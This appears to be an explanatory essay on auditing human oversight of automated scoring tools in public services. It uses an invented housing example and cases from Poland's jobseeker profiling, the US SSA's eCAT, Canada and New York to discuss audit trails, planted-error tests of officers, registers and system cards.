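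Vendors are usually the hardest for an applicant to hold accountable. May (2026) reports in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* that South Africa's social development department and its grants agency contracted commercial banks to verify applicants' income and pay out grants. Because the contract is between the government and the bank, an applicant whom the checks wrongly exclude has to pursue the agency, which may need the bank's help to find out what went wrong. The agency might recover its losses from a vendor whose mistake caused them, but only if the contract allows it, and the money would not automatically go to anyone who had been refused.

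An agency can't contract out of its duties to applicants. Arkansas had to defend its home care cuts even though a vendor had made one of the mistakes. The AI Act will give regulators direct power over providers, which should help with faulty software. But it doesn't give a refused applicant a simple claim for damages against the provider.

Canada and New York have both tried to define these responsibilities in advance. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020, including systems that only support an official's decision. Departments use a questionnaire to assign each system one of four impact levels. In December 2024, New York's governor signed a law on automated decisions by state agencies.

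| | Canada's directive | New York's law as signed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | A person must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels | A trained person must be able to approve, refuse or change benefit decisions |
| Assessment | Before launch, with updates when the system changes | Before use and at least every two years |
| Named responsibility | The senior official in charge of the programme | A person responsible for the human review signs the assessment |
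| Bias | Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards | The agency must stop using a system that it finds discriminatory |

New York's more demanding definition of human review requires the reviewer to understand how the system works and where it fails, and to have the power to change the result. The Australian delegate would not meet it for lack of that power, and many officers who have never seen the weights behind a score would probably not meet it either. But asking a reviewer to sign the assessment could make her the moral crumple zone that Elish describes, if the agency chose the system over her objections.

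Canada's directive puts the main responsibility higher up, with an official who can delay a launch, pay for more staff or abandon the system. This matches blame to power better. The directive also requires the government to keep a right to access and test vendors' proprietary software. It requires fuller explanations as the stakes rise, and at the higher levels the department must explain a refusal without waiting for the applicant to ask.

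Both have serious limits as law. The directive is an internal policy, so a refused applicant can't simply sue to enforce it, although she can challenge the decision itself in the Federal Court. It also doesn't bind the provinces and cities that run most social housing. New York's version was a statute, but amendments in early 2025 cut it back and put more emphasis on a public inventory of agencies' tools and on protecting state employees' jobs. A claimant may learn from an inventory that a tool exists, but she would still need the older right to notice and a hearing to find out what it did in her case.

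## Auditing a decision after a ranking has informed it

A reviewer needs an audit trail to find out what a scoring tool did in one claimant's case. This is the stored record from which the reviewer can reconstruct how an officer reached a decision. Audits of many decisions show whether officers correct the ranking's mistakes or simply approve whatever it produces. An agency needs both, because it can document a decision perfectly and still repeat the same mistake in many other cases.

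### Reconstructing one decision

In the invented town, an officer gave the second vacant flat to household C, although B ranked higher. If B asks for a review, the reviewer needs these records as they stood on the day of the decision:

| Record | In B's case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | The two-year residence rule and any clause on exceptions | The reviewer judges the officer by a later scheme |
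| Version of the points table or model | The table that gives 15 points for overcrowding | Nobody can recalculate B's 42 points |
| Input data and their edit history | Dates and letters, with who entered them and when | A typing error looks like a fact |
| Score and rank shown | B second with 42, C third with 29 | The reviewer blames the officer for ignoring figures she never saw |
| Explanation shown | The points for each circumstance | The reviewer can't tell whether she could have spotted a mistake |
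| Officer's identity and authority | Her name and the rule that lets her make exceptions | The reviewer can't tell whether the choice was hers to make |
| Action and reason | C instead of B, because of reported threats | A justified exception looks like favouritism |

The office has to save these records at the time of the decision, because rerunning the ranking six months later would give a different order. Some households will have earned another point for waiting, and others will have left the list. Allegheny County's housing score is even harder to reproduce, because it depends on how a client's total compares with other people's. The county would need to keep the model version and the comparison group as well as the client's data.

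An audit trail that covers only B and C would miss the worst mistakes in the example, which denied households D and E a home. The office should therefore store the whole list for each vacancy, including the people excluded and the rule applied to them. A reviewer could then find exclusions that depend on a single date and compare that date with the tenancy agreement, which would reveal E's mistyped year. D's missing doctor's letter is harder to find because nothing in the file refers to it, though a note that the man had mentioned his lungs would help.

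When several people use the same screen, it is easy to overlook who has authority. The US Social Security Administration, which runs federal disability benefits, handles this well in *General* (2025), an instruction on medical evaluations. A disability examiner may help to fill in the form, but only a medical or psychological consultant or a medical adviser may sign it. Signing stores the date and the signer's specialty, and the examiner can't edit the form after that. A reviewer can see who took responsibility for the medical finding, though not how carefully that person read the evidence.

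The records also have to last long enough for a family to discover a mistake. That may take years, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for automatic logs may be too short. Keeping everything is also risky, since C's file describes a violent former partner. The reviewer should see those details, but B needs to know only that the officer made an exception for safety.

### What six overrides in 1,000 decisions can mean

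Suppose a council's officers override a ranking in six of 1,000 decisions. This override rate of 0.6 per cent could mean that the ranking is good, but officers who approve everything without reading it would also produce a low rate.

To find out which it is, auditors put errors into 50 of the 1,000 files. Each is an error that an officer could discover from the documents she already has, such as a residence date that contradicts a tenancy agreement. The officers catch five of these errors, which account for five of their six overrides. The sixth override is in one of the other 950 files.

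The officers caught 10 per cent of the planted errors and overrode about 0.1 per cent of the other recommendations. At least five of their six overrides were right, so they clearly weren't overriding at random, but they let 45 of the 50 errors through. An office should not be satisfied that its officers reject wrong advice more often than right advice, because they can do that and still miss most of the wrong advice.

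Three quite different offices could report the same override rate. For simplicity, the table assumes that auditors know about every error.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Missed | Overrides of correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council in the example | 50 | 5 | 45 | 1 |
| Good ranking, attentive officers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor ranking, misguided overrides | 50 | 0 | 50 | 6 |

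With only 50 planted errors, the council's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 21 per cent. This range is wide, but it still refutes a claim that the council's officers catch most mistakes.

The test can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the files contain. Suppose the sixth override turns out to have corrected a genuine mistake. If officers notice real and planted errors equally often, then

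real errors ≈ real errors caught × planted errors ÷ planted errors caught = 1 × 50 ÷ 5 = 10.

About nine real errors would then remain in the files. An estimate based on one discovery is unreliable, but the method becomes useful as the numbers grow. It fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, which is likely if auditors invent them in a hurry.

Auditors who plant wrong scores to test officers must make sure that no real applicant loses a home as a result. They can disguise closed cases as new ones, or stop each test decision before it takes effect. They should plant scores that are too high as well as too low, because Allegheny's child welfare screeners were much better at resisting scores that were too low. They can't test for a badly chosen weight this way, because nothing in the file would contradict it. Nowak plants known answers in a synthetic population to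 test a model for rationing aid, but that checks the software, not the people who use it.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that agencies should assess the effectiveness of human control continuously and rigorously. A modest first step would be a yearly test of whether officers catch errors planted in the rankings.

### Outcomes, groups and officers

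Auditors can also check whether overrides turned out well. With only six, they should read every file. For the choice of C over B, they could find out whether C is now safe and whether B's health has got worse, but not what would have happened if B had got the flat. If there were hundreds of overrides, they could compare the results with those of similar households for whom officers followed the ranking. They also need to follow up some of the 994 approvals, where most of the missed errors are.

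Six overrides are too few to compare between ethnic groups or between men and women. An office could combine several years of data, and should count overrides that help an applicant separately from those that harm one. It would also need to look at earlier steps. In Allegheny, most of the remaining racial difference in housing services came through an alternative questionnaire, which a count of overrides would leave out.

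Comparing officers can be more revealing, provided the office assigns cases at random. Suppose five officers each handle 200 of the 1,000 files, including ten with planted errors, and one officer makes all six overrides. If all five were equally likely to override, the chance of one officer making all six would be 5 × (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 3,125. The officer who made them caught five of her ten planted errors, while her colleagues caught none of their 40. A manager who saw only the override rates would not know this and might suspect her of bending the rules.

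### Why Polish clerks rarely changed a profile

Poland's job centres had an override rate like the council's, but on a national scale. From 2014, they had to use a points system to sort every jobseeker into one of three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that software added up points for the answers to 24 questions. Jobseekers with more than 22 points went into the second profile, and those with more than 59 went into the third. Jobseekers got 7 points if they expected the job centre to find them work, and women got 1 point for their sex.

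Jobseekers in the second profile could get the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in the third profile, roughly a third of all jobseekers, could get almost none, though they could keep free health insurance without having to look for work.

The job centre clerk who interviewed a jobseeker also made the final classification and could reject the computer's result. Clerks changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles, according to ministry figures from 2015 in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a rate of just under 1 in 100. However, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, say only that it was below 4 per cent, so the rate may have varied over time or with the method of counting.

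Almost half the clerks (49.3 per cent) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how, but changes were rare. An average clerk had 234 jobseekers in 2014, so a change rate of 0.58 per cent amounts to between one and two people per clerk.

Clerks had practical reasons not to change the result. They had to justify any change in writing, which took time, and the ministry could inspect the justification. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch adds that clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Clerks were also in a hurry. In 2015, 69 per cent of the interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions the clerk had to fill in.

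Automation bias is therefore at best a partial explanation. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on the clerks' oversight. The audit trail was probably part of the problem, because only clerks who disagreed with the computer had to give reasons. An office could also ask for a short reason in a random sample of approvals.

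Many job centres were unhappy with the tool despite the low rate. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

Clerks also influenced profiles without overriding them. The questionnaire offered 22 answers about obstacles to finding work, but homelessness was not among them. One clerk ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Jobseekers couldn't see which answers the clerk had ticked, so they couldn't correct them.

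An auditor might detect some of this by checking the distribution of totals. If clerks had adjusted answers to get people into the second profile, unusually many jobseekers would have had 23 or 24 points and unusually few 21 or 22. The auditor could also compare the answers that different clerks recorded for similar jobseekers. Neither check would prove that a particular answer was false, but both could identify interviews to examine more closely.

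The ranking behind the profiles was poor. The law required profiles to match jobseekers' needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 20, 60 and 20 per cent of people in the three groups. It later quietly changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and expected this to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. Clerks changed about one profile in 170. An audit of clerks' overrides would have missed the ministry's much larger intervention, but a record of each version of the formula would have revealed it. A later statistical analysis, *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (2021), concluded that the tool failed basic standards for its data and statistical model.

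The government abolished profiling in 2019 for reasons other than the clerks' failure to correct it. The decision followed criticism from campaigners, the human rights commissioner and the national audit office, and a 2018 constitutional court ruling that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which personal data the tool could use. On the day of the ruling, the court also alerted lawmakers that the law didn't establish how long job centres should keep the profiling data or whether a clerk could correct the computer's result (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018). Only the staff handbook allowed corrections, so a reviewer would have found no clear legal authority for a clerk to override the tool.

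### What eCAT let examiners record

An audit trail can be complete and still mislead if the software has no place for an officer's real reason. The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) shows this risk, although it guided an officer's reasoning and didn't rank anyone. Examiners at the state agencies that make initial decisions on disability claims had to use it. Talbert describes how it led them through the five legal steps of a claim in a fixed order of screens and required fields. It then produced an explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appealed.

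If the screens leave out a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation will leave it out too. A judge then can't tell whether the examiner considered the argument and rejected it, or had nowhere to enter it. In one update, the agency altered eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use rule 204.00 to decide a claim. Talbert points out that the agency made this change in the software without amending the regulation.

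The example is weaker than Talbert suggests. If examiners were using the rule by mistake, it was sensible to prevent this. eCAT also had free-text boxes where examiners could explain some things that the fixed fields didn't cover. Structured screens also remind busy examiners to address every step. In *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), the SSA Office of the Inspector General found eCAT generally useful for documenting the analysis of claims.

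In Talbert's other, stronger example, US immigration authorities removed "release" from the recommendations that their risk assessment software could make about detained people. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases. A reviewer who opened a single file would see a recommendation to detain, but would not see that the software could no longer recommend anything more lenient.

*Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, a Social Security Administration notice archived in September 2024, states that eCAT no longer exists, although Talbert wrote in May 2026 as if it were still in use. The notice also shows how a change of software can change where examiners record their reasoning. In eCAT, examiners had to use the section for the official explanation to document each step in assessing whether a claimant's work skills would transfer to another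 job. In the new system, they were to put this in a case note. For claimants with mental impairments, examiners could enter the details of what the person could still do at work in a text box marked as optional. A hurried examiner might leave that box empty, and the file would still look complete.

The Social Security Administration's *Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026) still requires examiners to write an explanation that makes their analysis clear to later reviewers. To check whether the software lets them do this, an auditor could give examiners test cases that depend on unusual but lawful reasons and see where they enter those reasons. The agency should also keep a copy of the screens with each version of the software. A housing council could run the same test with household C. If its system offers only "medical" and "overcrowding" as reasons for an exception, an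 officer worried about violence will have to pick a false reason or give up on the exception.

### Registers, audit offices and system cards

The most basic problem is that people often don't know a tool exists, and public algorithm registers would help with this. An entry can set out the tool's purpose, the data it uses and what the officer is supposed to do. In Poland, campaigners had to go to court before the ministry released the questions and scoring rules, which a good register would have included from the start.

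But agencies write their own register entries. In its register, Amsterdam still praises the welfare model it abandoned after a disappointing pilot, and Britain's welfare department withholds details in 17 fields of its record on benefit advances. Entries also describe only how officers should use a tool. They would be more useful if each gave the number of decisions, the override rate and the result of the latest test with planted errors, though these figures wouldn't help household E find the mistyped year.

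National audit offices can examine an agency's own documents instead of relying on its description of a system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the job centres and found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met all its basic requirements.

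Audit offices also publish guidance, such as a 2021 framework from the US Government Accountability Office that groups an auditor's questions under governance, data, performance and monitoring. An agency could use such guidance to prepare its records for an audit, but it could also satisfy a checklist by writing a policy on human oversight that its officers have no time to follow. Audit offices examine a small selection of programmes, often years after they start. They don't reopen individual cases, so the Polish auditors' findings didn't provide a training place for a jobseeker whom the tool had wrongly put in the third profile in 2015.

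System cards are scorecards that summarise a formal audit of one system. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes 56 criteria for such audits, developed from a literature review and a focus group of experts. The criteria cover the development, assessment, mitigation of problems and assurance of each of four parts of a system: its data, model, code and wider use. Cards would let a council compare two vendors' tools before buying one, and could show that nobody had tested a model on local applicants.

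The cards have two weaknesses for this purpose. Gursoy and Kakadiaris designed them for machine learning, so a council might not think to use one for a simple points table, even though Poland's points system did a lot of harm. A card also describes a system at one moment. Allegheny's housing model ran for almost five years on training data that ended in 2019, and a card written at its launch would have overstated the model's quality more each year. An agency should therefore renew the card whenever the model, the rules or the officers' instructions change. It would still need a planted-error test to show whether officers notice mistakes.

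### A queue that rejects nobody

Nowak proposes a stricter limit on the software itself, under which it may queue cases for a person to review but may never reject anyone on its own. This is one laboratory's design rule for humanitarian aid, published in November 2026, not a law. In the laboratory's planned system, a person sets the weights, can veto the ranking and can ask why a household is ranked where it is. The laboratory has so far trained the model only on synthetic data, so there is no evidence about how aid workers would use the queue.

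The rule would make every formal refusal traceable to a person, who would have to give a reason. This could have helped the South Africans whom automated bank checks wrongly excluded from a social grant.

Where help is scarce, a low place in a queue can amount to a rejection. Suppose 1,000 households are waiting and the year's homes run out after officers have reviewed the first 200 files. The other 800 households go without a home that year and without an officer's review, without the software having marked anyone as rejected. Nowak cites an aid programme in Togo that ranked people by mobile phone data and, in a rural evaluation, missed 53 per cent of the households it should have reached. Those households would also have gone without if the ranking had been used as a queue and the money had run out at the same point.

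An agency that adopts the rule should measure how many people in the queue an officer has considered, and how long the others have waited. It could also have officers read a random sample of files from the bottom of the ranking each month. If they find many urgent cases there, either the ranking is wrong or the agency has too few homes, and the audit should establish which.

The rule gives even less protection to people whom a model selects for benefit checks, because being put in the queue for human review is itself the burden.
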